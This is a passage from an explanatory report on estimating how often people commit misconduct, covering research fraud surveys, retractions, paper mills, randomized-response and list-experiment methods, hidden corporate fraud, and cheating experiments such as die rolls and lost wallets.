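About half of the Dutch respondents (51.3%) frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices. "Frequently" meant a score of 5 or more on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The most common were failing to submit sound studies with negative results (17.5%), saying too little about a study's flaws (17%) and supervising junior colleagues poorly (15%). A researcher can do any of these for lack of time or skill, so the 51.3% is not a rate of misconduct.

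The share of scientists who have ever used a questionable practice can also give a misleading idea of how often they use it. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries. Nine in ten admitted using at least one such practice in recent publications. But when asked how often they used each practice, they reported rates about three times lower, on average, than the share who had used it at all. Schneider and colleagues conclude that most researchers use several of these practices occasionally, and that few use any one systematically.

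### Retractions, images and raw data

Published papers offer evidence of misconduct that doesn't depend on scientists admitting it. Journals retract papers they no longer consider reliable, and Fanelli cites an estimate that they had retracted 0.02% of the papers in PubMed, the main biomedical database, because of misconduct. That estimate predates 2009, and retractions have since become far more common. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley alone retracted nearly 11,000 papers in two years, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*.

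Not every retraction indicates misconduct, because authors also retract papers when they discover errors. *Supplementary Table 3. Proportion of misconduct* compiles studies of why journals retracted papers. Misconduct accounted for 26% of retractions of systematic reviews published outside the Cochrane network, 55% of retractions from open-access journals and 85% of retractions from Brazil. Some of this spread is due to the studies' small samples, with only 65 papers in the Brazilian one. Retraction notices can also be vague, so whoever classifies them has to guess.

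Checking every paper gives a better estimate than waiting for someone to complain. When *The Journal of Cell Biology* examined the images in 800 submitted papers, it found improper manipulation in eight, or 1%. That is 50 times the rate of retractions for misconduct that Fanelli cites. With only eight cases, the true rate could easily be from 0.4% to 2%. The check would also have missed any fraud not visible in the images, such as invented numbers in a table.

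Fabrication can be easier to detect in raw data than in a finished manuscript. It is easy to invent a believable average for a group of patients, but much harder to invent hundreds of believable individual records, and the spreadsheet may contain copied rows or impossible values. The anaesthetist John Carlisle reported in 2021 that he identified far more false trials when he had access to the raw data than when he did not.

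Fanelli reports that in routine audits between 1977 and 1990, the US Food and Drug Administration found flaws in 10% to 20% of studies and judged 2% of clinical investigators guilty of serious misconduct. Routine audits should be less biased towards suspicious cases than investigations that begin with a complaint. The 2% is close to the share of scientists who admit altering data, though the two figures cover different people and different offences.

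### Paper mills

A paper mill is a business that fabricates research papers and sells either the papers or places on their author lists. The cancer study estimates that mills have produced more than 400,000 suspected papers in the past 20 years. If we assume that journals published an average of two million papers a year over that time, suspected mill papers would make up about 1% of the total.

Estimates of paper mills' share of submissions vary widely. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* puts it at 2% across all disciplines, while *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites a range of 2% to 46% for manuscripts journals received between 2019 and 2021. The high end presumably comes from journals that mills had targeted. A mill can send a rejected paper to one journal after another, so mills' share of submissions may exceed their share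 of distinct papers.

Journals have been slow to remove these papers. By March 2021, the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and other investigators had listed more than 1,300 documents that they suspected came from paper mills, and journals had retracted 370 of them, according to *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*. Some of the rest may be genuine, but a count of retractions at that time would have missed most of the papers on the list.

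Richardson and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) studied organised fraud and looked for paper mills by examining networks, including implausible ties between authors and editors. In a response titled *Confronting the inevitable*, Singer (2025) says fraud has become "a business model" and warns that AI text generators are pushing its cost towards zero. The same kind of automation helps investigators, since checking author-editor ties by hand across thousands of papers would take far too long.

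Paper mills make the number of fraudulent papers a less reliable guide to the number of dishonest scientists. Investigators traced 450 publications, listing more than 800 authors from 300 universities, to a single mill. A few employees could have written all of them, so the share of fabricated papers can rise steeply while the share of people who fabricate data barely changes. Surveys may also miss the mill's customers, because someone who buys a place on a fabricated paper has committed misconduct but could truthfully say he had never made up data.

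### From suspected cases to official findings

In a 2008 *Nature* paper, Titus and colleagues used a survey to estimate that scientists with US federal funding saw more than 2,000 possible cases of misconduct a year. The federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI) was handling about 24 investigations a year.

*Observing and Reporting Suspected Misconduct in Biomedical Research* (Wells, 2006) is the full report on the Gallup survey behind this estimate. Gallup wrote to 4,298 senior scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), choosing only one from each department so that no two would describe the same incident. About half (2,212) replied. Reviewers rejected incidents that did not meet the federal definition of misconduct. That left 164 respondents (7.4%) who had seen at least one case in their own department in three years, and 201 incidents in all.

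That is 67 incidents a year, or 3% of the number of respondents. To be cautious, the researchers assumed that everyone who had not replied had seen nothing, which halved the rate to 1.5%. They then multiplied it by the roughly 155,000 people whom the NIH supported:

155,000 × 1.5% ≈ 2,325 incidents a year

The caution about non-respondents doesn't remove a more serious problem. The 3% is the number of incidents *seen* per observer, and each observer was watching a group of colleagues. Multiplying it by 155,000 treats every one of those people as if they had a separate group to watch, so the same incident could be counted many times. If each respondent could see the conduct of *m* people, the total would be:

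155,000 × 3% ÷ *m* = 4,650 ÷ *m*

Halving the rate has the same effect as setting *m* at 2. Most respondents worked in departments of up to 40 professionals, so *m* could well have been 10 or 20, which would give 470 or 230 incidents a year. *How Common is Bad Behavior in Science?* (Pimple, 2016) lists a re-analysis by Judith Swazey that arrived at about 300, which the formula gives when *m* is about 15. Wells acknowledges that the extrapolation could be too high or too low, because senior scientists may not hear about every incident in a large department.

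The same report allows a comparison at each stage between a suspicion and a federal finding.

| Stage | Cases per year |
|---|---|
| Suspected incidents, as extrapolated from the survey | About 2,300 |
| Incidents reported to university officials, also extrapolated | About 1,350 |
| Allegations in institutions' annual reports to ORI, 1993–2006 | 114 |
| Investigations that reached ORI | 24 |
| Federal findings of misconduct | 12 |

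The biggest drop is between the reports officials should have received and the allegations institutions passed on. Dividing the top two figures by 10 or so to correct for double counting would remove most of that drop. The argument that universities suppress reports on a large scale therefore depends heavily on the extrapolation. The fall from 114 to 12 doesn't depend on it, but many of those allegations were presumably mistaken or too weak to prove. Only about 6% of the allegations ORI received between 1994 and 2003 ended in a finding of misconduct.

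The number of federal findings has fallen further in recent years. The figures below come from the Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
| Cases closed | 119 | 177 |
| – before a full investigation | 39 | 50 |
| – institution found no misconduct and ORI agreed | 31 | 43 |
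| – institution found misconduct, but ORI declined to pursue it | 43 | 82 |
| – federal finding of misconduct | 6 | 2 |

Retraction Watch's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) says that the two misconduct findings in 2025 were the fewest since at least 2006, and that the office (ORI) averages about ten a year. It also describes staff cuts and frequent changes of director at ORI, so the drop of about two-thirds from 2024 doesn't show that misconduct fell by as much. The number of cases that ORI declined to pursue after an institution had found misconduct almost doubled in 2025. These closures don't clear the researcher, because ORI may decline a case when it considers the institution's own penalties sufficient.

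Federal findings for 2025 cover two cases, while institutions' own findings cover about 84. The larger number is the better guide to misconduct established by investigation. It still leaves out cases that never reached an investigation, and it is not a true yearly incidence because some of the cases began in earlier years.

### Why the rates differ by orders of magnitude

| What the source counts | Unit | Period | Rate |
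|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication or falsification, estimated by randomized response in the Netherlands | Researchers | Three years | 8.3% |
| Altered data, admitted in the surveys Fanelli pooled | Scientists | Mostly ever | 2% |
| Serious misconduct, established by US trial audits | Clinical investigators | 1977–90 | 2% |
| Manipulated images, found by a journal | Submitted papers | Not applicable | 1% |
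| Retractions for misconduct, before 2009 | Published papers | Not applicable | 0.02% |
| Federal findings, at 12 a year | NIH-supported researchers | One year | 0.008% |

The 2% of scientists who admit altering data is about 250 times the yearly rate of federal findings, but the admissions cover a whole career to date. Suppose the scientists in Fanelli's surveys had been working for 10 to 20 years on average, and each offender had altered data in only one of those years. The yearly rate would then be 0.1% to 0.2%, or 155 to 310 cases among 155,000 researchers. That is still 13 to 26 times the 12 federal findings, and the difference would be cases that nobody noticed, reported or proved.

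Counting papers instead of people also lowers the rate. If 1,000 scientists each lead 20 papers in a career, and 2% of the scientists falsify one paper each, 20 of the 20,000 papers are false, or 0.1%. If those 20 scientists falsify five papers each, the share is 0.5%. Fanelli notes that known offenders have usually committed misconduct more than once, so the higher figure may be closer to the truth. These shares are 5 and 25 times the 0.02% of papers that journals had retracted for misconduct.

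The estimated share of misconduct missing from the official record depends mainly on which survey is right. US institutions or ORI found misconduct in 84 cases in 2025. If the workforce is still about 155,000, that would be between a quarter and a half of a year's cases on Fanelli's figures. The Dutch rate is 2.8% a year if each offender offended in only one of the three years. At that rate, the same workforce would produce about 4,300 cases a year, and the official record would contain about 2% of them.

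## Estimating misconduct that is neither caught nor admitted

Official records leave out offenders who are never caught, and some of those offenders also lie in surveys. Some researchers design survey questions so that an honest answer can't incriminate anyone, as the Dutch survey of researchers tried to do. Others look for an event that suddenly exposed hidden cases, and compare those cases with the ones found in normal times.

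### Randomized response

S. L. Warner proposed the first of these survey designs, randomized response, in 1965. Each respondent privately spins a pointer or rolls a die. With probability *p* it selects a sensitive statement, such as "I have falsified data". Otherwise it selects the opposite, "I have never falsified data". The respondent answers "yes" if the selected statement is true and "no" if it is false. The interviewer never learns which statement was selected, so a "yes" does not show that the respondent has falsified data.

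Let π be the share of people who have falsified data. The "yes" answers come from offenders who got the first statement and non-offenders who got the second, so the share of "yes" answers, λ, is:

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)

The researcher chooses *p* and counts λ, and can then solve for π:

π = (λ + *p* − 1) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scientists (2%) have falsified data, and *p* is 0.7. On average, 14 of the 20 get the first statement and say "yes", and 294 of the other 980 get the second and say "yes". That makes 308, and (0.308 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4 recovers the 2%. Only 14 of the 308 have falsified data, so a "yes" raises the chance that a given scientist has done so from 2% to 4.5%.

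This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the variance of the estimate would be π(1 − π) ÷ *n* for *n* respondents. In randomized response, the pointer adds noise. *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025), a computer science paper on collecting data privately, gives a formula for this noise, which comes to *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (2*p* − 1)² ÷ *n* for an estimated share. In the example, the sampling term is 0.0196 ÷ *n* and the noise term is 1.3125 ÷ *n*, so randomized response would need about 68 times as many respondents as a direct question to be equally precise. With 1,000 scientists, its standard error is 3.6 percentage points, nearly twice the rate being estimated.

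The sample needs less enlargement when the misconduct is more common. If 30% of the scientists had falsified data, the sample would need to be only about seven times as large. Raising *p* to 0.8 also reduces the ratio, from 68 to 24 at 2% prevalence, but each "yes" then reveals more about the person who gave it.

Later versions changed the instructions. In the forced-response version, the device assigns some people to answer truthfully and others to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. In the unrelated-question version, it assigns some people a harmless question instead.

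### The crosswise model

In the crosswise model, the respondent considers two questions, such as "Have you ever falsified data?" and "Was your mother born in January or February?", and reports only whether the two answers are the same or different. Neither reply is obviously the safe one, and nobody has to give a false answer or use a pointer or die.

The formula is Warner's, with *p* now the chance of a "yes" to the birthday question, about one in six. If 2% of people have falsified data, the share who report "the same" will be 0.02 × 1/6 + 0.98 × 5/6, or 82%. The method still needs a sample about 17 times as large as a direct question would if everyone answered it honestly.

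*Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model* lists studies in which the crosswise model gave higher estimates than direct questions for plagiarism, tax evasion and steroid use among bodybuilders. Researchers have usually assumed that higher estimates are more accurate, because people deny things they have done but rarely confess to things they haven't. This "more-is-better" assumption fails if some respondents misunderstand or ignore the instructions.

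### Random answers and rare conduct

Suppose a share *g* of respondents pick one of the two replies at random. For both Warner's design and the crosswise model, the estimate becomes:

(1 − *g*)π + *g*/2

If the true prevalence is 2% and 5% of people answer at random, the estimate is 0.95 × 2% + 2.5%, or 4.4%. The bias doesn't depend on *p*, so a different pointer or birthday question won't remove it, and neither will a larger sample. At a true prevalence of 30%, the estimate would be 31%, a small error, but at 0.1% it would be 2.6%, or 26 times the true figure.

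A similar bias could explain part of the Dutch survey's 4.3% estimate for fabrication. The size of the bias would depend on the survey's exact design and on how many people answered carelessly.

Respondents who refuse to say "yes" cause the opposite error. If 5% of the scientists in the earlier example said "no" whatever the pointer selected, the estimate would fall from 2% to −1.9%.

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested for false positives by asking about things that apply to almost nobody. In a health survey of 1,685 members of a German online panel, they asked whether respondents had ever received a donor organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Of the nearly 550 people asked directly, none reported having received a donor organ and two reported having had Chagas disease. The crosswise model estimates were 8% and 5%.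 If random answering alone caused the false positives, between 10% and 16% of respondents answered at random.

The same survey shows that a plausible total is not enough to validate a method. Höglinger and Diekmann also asked whether people lacked the German university entrance qualification, and compared the answers with what the same people had reported earlier. The crosswise model misclassified 7% of those who had the qualification as lacking it, but false denials offset these false admissions almost exactly, so the overall estimate looked correct.

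Höglinger and Jann set a harder test, in which they knew or could infer how many respondents had cheated. They gave 6,152 US online workers the chance to win $2 in one of two dice games:

- In one game, players privately predicted a roll and then reported whether they had been right. One in six should have been, and the excess of winners implied that about 25% had cheated.
- In the other, players had to roll a six, and the computer recorded the result. About 5% cheated.

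The researchers then asked the players whether they had reported honestly. Only 10% of the cheats in the prediction game admitted cheating when asked directly. The forced-response version of the question did no better, and the unrelated-question version reached 15%, which was not a significant improvement.

The crosswise model drew admissions from nearly 30% of the cheats, but it also counted 11% of the honest players as cheats. Its overall estimate of a little over 15% was closer to the true rate of 25% than any other method's. However, about eight of those 15 percentage points came from honest players wrongly counted as cheats, because honest players outnumbered cheats three to one.

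In the game with recorded rolls, about 70% of the cheats confessed when asked directly, perhaps because they realised the researchers could check. The crosswise model again wrongly counted about 12% of honest players as cheats, and it overstated the cheating rate by eight percentage points. The participants were online workers playing for small sums, and some may have sincerely misremembered the rules. Still, false-positive rates of 11% or 12% would result if more than a fifth of people answered at random. If 20% did so (*g* = 20%), a true prevalence of 2% would appear as 11.6%.

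### Correcting for careless answers

Questions with a known answer of zero can also help correct an estimate. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) builds on this idea. If such a question produces an estimate of 2.5%, then *g* is 5%, and an estimate of 4.4% for the sensitive question becomes (4.4% − 2.5%) ÷ 0.95, or 2%. The correction assumes that people are equally careless on both questions. It also subtracts one noisy estimate from another. With 2,000 respondents and the birthday question above, the corrected figure would have a standard error of nearly two points, about as large as the estimate.

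Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, point out that dropping respondents who fail attention checks can also introduce substantial bias, because the checks misclassify some people. They show that three separate checks are enough to estimate the share of attentive respondents, as long as the checks' errors are unrelated after accounting for attentiveness and background characteristics.

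Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) still defend the crosswise model. In *More than random responding*, they designed a study to separate random answers from a real reduction in dishonest ones, and they argue that the model's estimates are valid. They used an extended version that gives two random groups birthday questions with complementary probabilities, such as one in six and five in six. A general preference for replying "the same" would make the groups' estimates differ, but purely random answers would not, because they move both estimates towards 50% by the same amount.

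### List experiments

In a list experiment, a random half of the sample reports how many items on a harmless list apply to them, and the other half does the same for that list plus the sensitive item. The estimated prevalence is the difference between the two groups' average counts:

π = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) illustrates the method with a survey taken after Kenya's 2007 election. The control group's list had four items, such as seeing campaign posters or meeting a politician. One treatment group's list also included "You received money from a party or politician". The printed counts average 1.73 for the control group and 1.93 for this treatment group, which implies that about 20% had received money, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 30%.

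Another group's list added voting for a party or politician because of such a payment. That group's average was 1.96, which implies that 23% had done so. The share of people swayed by money can't exceed the share who received it, but the three-point discrepancy is well within the margin of error.

List experiments rely on two assumptions, set out in *Hidden Topics* (2026), which tries the method on AI models. Adding the sensitive item must not change people's answers to the other items, and people must report their totals truthfully. Anyone to whom every item applies has a reason to lie, because a truthful total would reveal that the sensitive item applies to them. In Kenya, 12 of the 653 people whose list included receiving money gave the maximum count of five.

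List experiments are also very imprecise. Blair and colleagues calculate that when the true prevalence is 50%, a list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. The gap is far wider for rare conduct, because most of the noise comes from the harmless items and doesn't shrink as the sensitive conduct becomes rarer. With the same assumptions about those items, a list experiment on conduct with a 2% prevalence would need roughly 150 times as many respondents as an honestly answered direct question.

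Direct questions give biased estimates because people don't answer them honestly, but list experiments give noisier ones. According to the later *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment is more accurate only if under-reporting exceeds 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 points with 2,000. If 2% of people have engaged in some form of misconduct, under-reporting can't exceed two points, so a direct question put to 2,000 people would usually give a better estimate than a list experiment of the same size, even if every offender lied.

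Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases. In the 196 where researchers expected under-reporting, direct questions gave rates that were on average 3.5 percentage points lower. For vote buying, the topic closest to misconduct, the average gap was 8.4 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 13.3. These averages can't be applied to fraud or falsification, because most of the studies covered political attitudes and behaviour. Adding 3.5 points would also nearly triple a reported rate of 2% but raise a rate of 30% only to 33.5%.

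In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists, only one of which includes the sensitive item. Averaging the two resulting estimates roughly halves the variance. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) uses this design alongside a direct question to estimate how many online survey participants submit answers written with AI. Tests found no sign that the sensitive item changed people's other answers. However, the estimate differed by 6.7 points depending on which list came first, with an interval from −3.6 to 17.2. The order may have had no effect, but that much uncertainty would obscure a true rate of 2%. In *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann look for false positives in list experiments as well as in the crosswise model.

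### Hidden fraud at Arthur Andersen's clients

Estimates that don't rely on anyone's answers avoid these problems. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for old problems. Journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) also examined these companies more closely.

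Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Since an exposed rate is the true rate multiplied by the share detected, their argument needs only two steps:

1. If both groups had the same true rate before the collapse, dividing one exposed rate by the other cancels it out. What remains is the ratio of the two detection rates.
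2. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, their detection rate was 1, and the ratio is simply the detection rate at other companies.

They repeated the calculation for four measures of fraud or misreporting. The case counts below are worked back from the published totals and ratios.

| Measure | Andersen clients | Other companies | Implied share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
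| Securities fraud exposed through auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Accounts restated, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits by shareholders | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Accounting enforcement by the US securities regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that 33% of fraud is detected in normal times, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. They base it on the first two measures, because new auditors were most likely to find that kind of problem. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing by 0.33 gives a true rate of about 10%. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), put detection at a quarter and the true rate at one company in seven, so the estimate has changed somewhat with the data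 and methods.

Evidence supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, even though a court convicted the firm of obstructing justice (a verdict later overturned on appeal). On eight measures of actual or suspected manipulation from 1998 to 2000, its clients did no worse than other companies once size, debt, profitability and industry were taken into account. There was also no difference between the two groups among matched companies in Texas, Enron's home state. In 2004–06, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups' rates of exposed fraud were not significantly different. That also suggests the scrutiny had uncovered frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just exposing them sooner.

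The 29% estimate is fragile. It is based on 21 cases and rises to 59% if communication and transport companies are left out. The estimate from restated accounts is much more stable, staying between 30% and 40% whichever industry or region is left out.

Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate of fraud as a lower bound because it assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud, which is almost certainly false. If investigators found only half the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the detection rate elsewhere would be about 17%, or one fraud in six.

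The method could also overstate how much fraud was hidden, because some of the extra cases at former Andersen clients may not have been fraud. Nervous new auditors may have reversed honest judgements, and lawyers may have found suspicious-looking companies easier to sue. The lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court established intent.

### How far to scale up recorded rates

The survey techniques don't support a multiplier for rare misconduct, because a few careless answers can produce most of the estimate. But they show that direct admissions can fall far below the true rate. The dice games imply between 1.4 and 10 cheats for every one who confesses, depending on whether the players thought anyone could check. The table compares the Andersen estimate with others that start from recorded cases.

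| Type of misconduct and basis for the estimate | Actual cases per recorded case |
|---|---|
| Fraud at large companies, Dyck and colleagues' best estimate | 3 (2.2 to 4.1) |
| Manipulated company accounts, Zakolyukina's 2018 model | About 17 |
| Falsified research, admissions in Fanelli's surveys against US findings in 2025 | 2 to 4 |
| Falsified research, the Dutch survey against the same findings | About 50 |

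The two largest figures are the least reliable. Zakolyukina's model, which Dyck and colleagues cite, classes 73% of chief executives as manipulating their accounts, so it must include conduct much milder than fraud. The Dutch figure depends on randomized response and on the assumption that Dutch and American researchers behave alike. The range of 2 to 4 from Fanelli's surveys is probably too low, since it is correct only if every offender confessed. If only half did, the range becomes 4 to 8.

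A multiplier of about 3 is therefore a reasonable starting point for serious misconduct, with 2 as a plausible minimum. Multipliers up to 10 are credible where few people could notice the misconduct, but higher ones need specific evidence. Large companies are watched by auditors, regulators and short sellers, whereas a nurse or lawyer working alone may have nobody watching. A deliberate airliner crash is very hard to miss, so its multiplier must be close to 1. Estimates based on formal sanctions need a further adjustment because some known cases go unpunished. Only about half the US doctors whose hospitals had restricted or removed their privileges ever faced action from a licensing board, so the multiplier for sanctions would be about 2 even if hospitals noticed all misconduct.

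A multiplier for cases is also too high for people, because repeat offenders have more chances to be caught. If each offence has an independent one-in-three chance of detection, the multiplier is 3 for offences but only 1.4 for people who commit three of them. Between 2% and 5% of financial advisers have a record of knowing or reckless misconduct, so multipliers between 1.4 and 3 would put the true share at roughly 3% to 15%. That assumes advisers' offences are detected as often as corporate fraud is, which nobody has tested.

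## Cheating rates in experiments

Records and surveys rarely show how many chances people had to break a rule, but experimenters know the exact number because they create the chances themselves. In hundreds of experiments where people could lie for money without being punished, on average between a quarter and a half of those who could gain by lying did so. Most participants were students playing for small sums, however, and only a few experiments involved professionals.

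### The die-roll task

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, designed the most copied version of the experiment. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and typed in the result. They received one Swiss franc for reporting a one, two for a two, and so on up to five francs (about $4), but nothing for a six. They could roll again as often as they liked, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted. The experimenters stayed out of the room and could not tell whether any one student had lied. But a fair die lands on each number a sixth of the time, and the numbers reported by the 389 first-time participants were far from evenly distributed.

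| Payment claimed (francs) | Share of students | Share if everyone were honest | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 16.7% | −10.2 |
| 1 | 7.2% | 16.7% | −9.5 |
| 2 | 11.6% | 16.7% | −5.1 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 16.7% | −4.1 |
| 4 | 27.2% | 16.7% | +10.6 |
| 5 | 35.0% | 16.7% | +18.3 |

How many students lied? The same figures give several answers:

- Claims of four and five francs exceeded their honest share by 10.6 and 18.3 points. At least 29% of students must therefore have claimed more than they rolled, give or take a few points for luck.
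- A sixth of students should have rolled a six and earned nothing, but only 6.4% reported one. That is 39% of the expected number, so about 61% of those who rolled a six lied about it.
- The extra 18.3% who claimed five francs came from the five-sixths of students who had rolled something else. Dividing 18.3% by five-sixths gives 22%, which is the most that can have been willing to lie for the full amount whatever they rolled.

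Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that 39% of people are honest. Strictly, this figure describes only students who rolled a six, the worst possible roll. Someone who would lie about a six might report a three truthfully, because they would gain less by lying.

Many of the liars did not claim the maximum. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi think that students who falsely claimed four francs were disguising the lie, from themselves or from others. Modesty can't explain much of this, because when the researchers let 34 other students choose their own payment without rolling a die, 29 took the full five francs. The reports did not change significantly when the researchers tripled the payments, or when they used sealed envelopes so that they could not link a claim to a person.

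The arithmetic is simpler when a game has only two outcomes:

share of losers who lie = (share claiming a win − true chance of winning) ÷ (1 − true chance of winning)

If 65% of a group claim to have won a coin toss and only half did, 15% of the group lied. Only the half who lost had a reason to lie, so the rate of lying among them is 0.15 ÷ 0.5, or 30%. Researchers usually quote the 30%, which is a rate per opportunity to cheat.

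### How the rate varies by task

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined more than 550 experiments, with 44,050 participants, that used one of four tasks. In coin-flip and die-roll tasks, people report a random result that only they can see. In a matrix task, people search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten, then report how many grids they solved. In a sender-receiver game, the sender knows which of two options pays the receiver more, and can send a true or false message about it. The receiver chooses an option without knowing the payments, so a successful lie takes money from another participant. In the other tasks, the money usually comes from the experimenter.

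Gerlach and colleagues used two measures. One is the share of people who lied at all. The other compares what people claimed with what they could have claimed:

share of possible gain taken = (average claim − honest average) ÷ (maximum claim − honest average)

The Zurich students claimed 3.52 francs on average, out of a maximum of 5. Honest claims would have averaged 2.50 francs, so the students took 41% of the possible gain from cheating.

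| Task | Share of possible gain taken | Share of people who lied |
|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | 31% | 30% (of those who lost) |
| Die roll | 30% | 52% (at most) |
| Matrix | 17% | 48% |

About as many people lied in matrix tasks as in die-roll tasks, but those in matrix tasks took much less. In 91% of the matrix experiments, nobody honestly solved every grid, so a claim to have done so would have looked implausible. Some of the false claims may also have been mistakes, because people can miscount their answers or wrongly believe they found a pair. Like the 61% in Zurich, the 52% for die rolls is an upper limit because it comes from people who rolled the worst number and had the most to gain from lying.

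The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments that used the same task. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals or researchers to favour some results over others. Correcting for it lowered the estimated share of liars in coin-flip tasks. Some well-known studies of how to make people more honest have failed to replicate or been retracted, which is another reason for caution about this literature.

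The chance of lying fell by about 0.28 percentage points with each year of age. Half the participants were 24 or younger, so a workforce with an average age of 42 might have a rate about five points lower. Men lied slightly more often than women (42% against 38%), and economics students lied no more often than others. The setting made a larger difference, with about 49% of people lying in laboratory experiments and 26% in field experiments. Part of that gap arose because field researchers tended to use different tasks, but 15 points remained after adjusting for this and other differences.

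### How little of the possible gain people take

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies in which 44,390 people in 47 countries reported random outcomes such as die rolls and coin tosses. They excluded matrix tasks and sender-receiver games. On average, people took 23% of the extra money they could have gained by lying. In a game with a maximum payment of $1, where honest reports would earn an average of 50 cents, they would take home about 62 cents.

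The figure is lower than the about 30% that Gerlach and colleagues found for the same kinds of task, probably because the two teams selected and weighted experiments differently. Both results contradict the traditional economic assumption that people will lie whenever they would gain from it and can't be caught.

Higher stakes made little difference. The most that people could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and each extra dollar raised or lowered the share they took by at most half a percentage point. The evidence on the effect of experience is mixed. Abeler and colleagues found that people who made repeated reports claimed somewhat less. But among 111 people who took part in the Zurich experiments twice, the share claiming one of the two highest payments rose from 52% to 77%. They had returned for a separate session, and may have had time to realise that nothing had happened to those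 who lied.

Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why so many tell the truth. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether their result was high-paying or low-paying. When the researchers raised the true chance of the high payment from 10% to 60%, the share of people willing to lie for it rose by almost 30 percentage points. Claiming the high payment is more believable when more people really draw it. In another experiment, people exaggerated less when a computer recorded the true result, even though the researchers could not link a lie to anyone's name. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people care both about being honest and about appearing honest. If professionals are similar, false claims that resemble ordinary ones, such as a slightly inflated expense, should be much more common than conspicuous lies.

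### Lost wallets

The largest field experiment tested people at work who did not know they were in a study. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistants took them to banks, hotels, post offices, cultural venues such as museums, and public offices such as police stations and courts. They gave the wallet to an employee at the counter, said they had found it in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held local currency worth $13.45.

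Employees contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the US, the UK and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. Employees in those three countries reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one.

These results contradicted people's predictions. A sample of 299 people predicted that Americans would return 73% of the empty wallets but only 55% of those with the most money. The 279 academic economists surveyed made somewhat better predictions, but they also expected the rate to fall slightly as the sum rose. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the actual pattern, since security cameras and witnesses made little difference to it. Cohn and colleagues suggest that keeping a wallet feels more like stealing when it contains more money. Concern for the owner also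 mattered, since employees were nine percentage points less likely to report a wallet with money if it contained no key.

The other 49% of employees did not necessarily steal the money. Employees did not report 60% of the wallets that held no cash, so much of the failure to report must be due to forgetfulness, lack of time or indifference. An employee who put a wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back would also count as not reporting it. Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, and national wealth explained only part of the variation. A single rate for humans would therefore depend heavily on which countries the researchers chose.

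### Bankers and their jobs

*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) reports an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in the industry for 11.5 years on average. A random half answered seven questions about their job, such as which bank they worked for, while the others answered questions about unrelated matters, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but participants received their winnings only if they had won at least as much as a randomly chosen participant in a pilot study. The researchers added this rule to imitate the competitiveness of banking.

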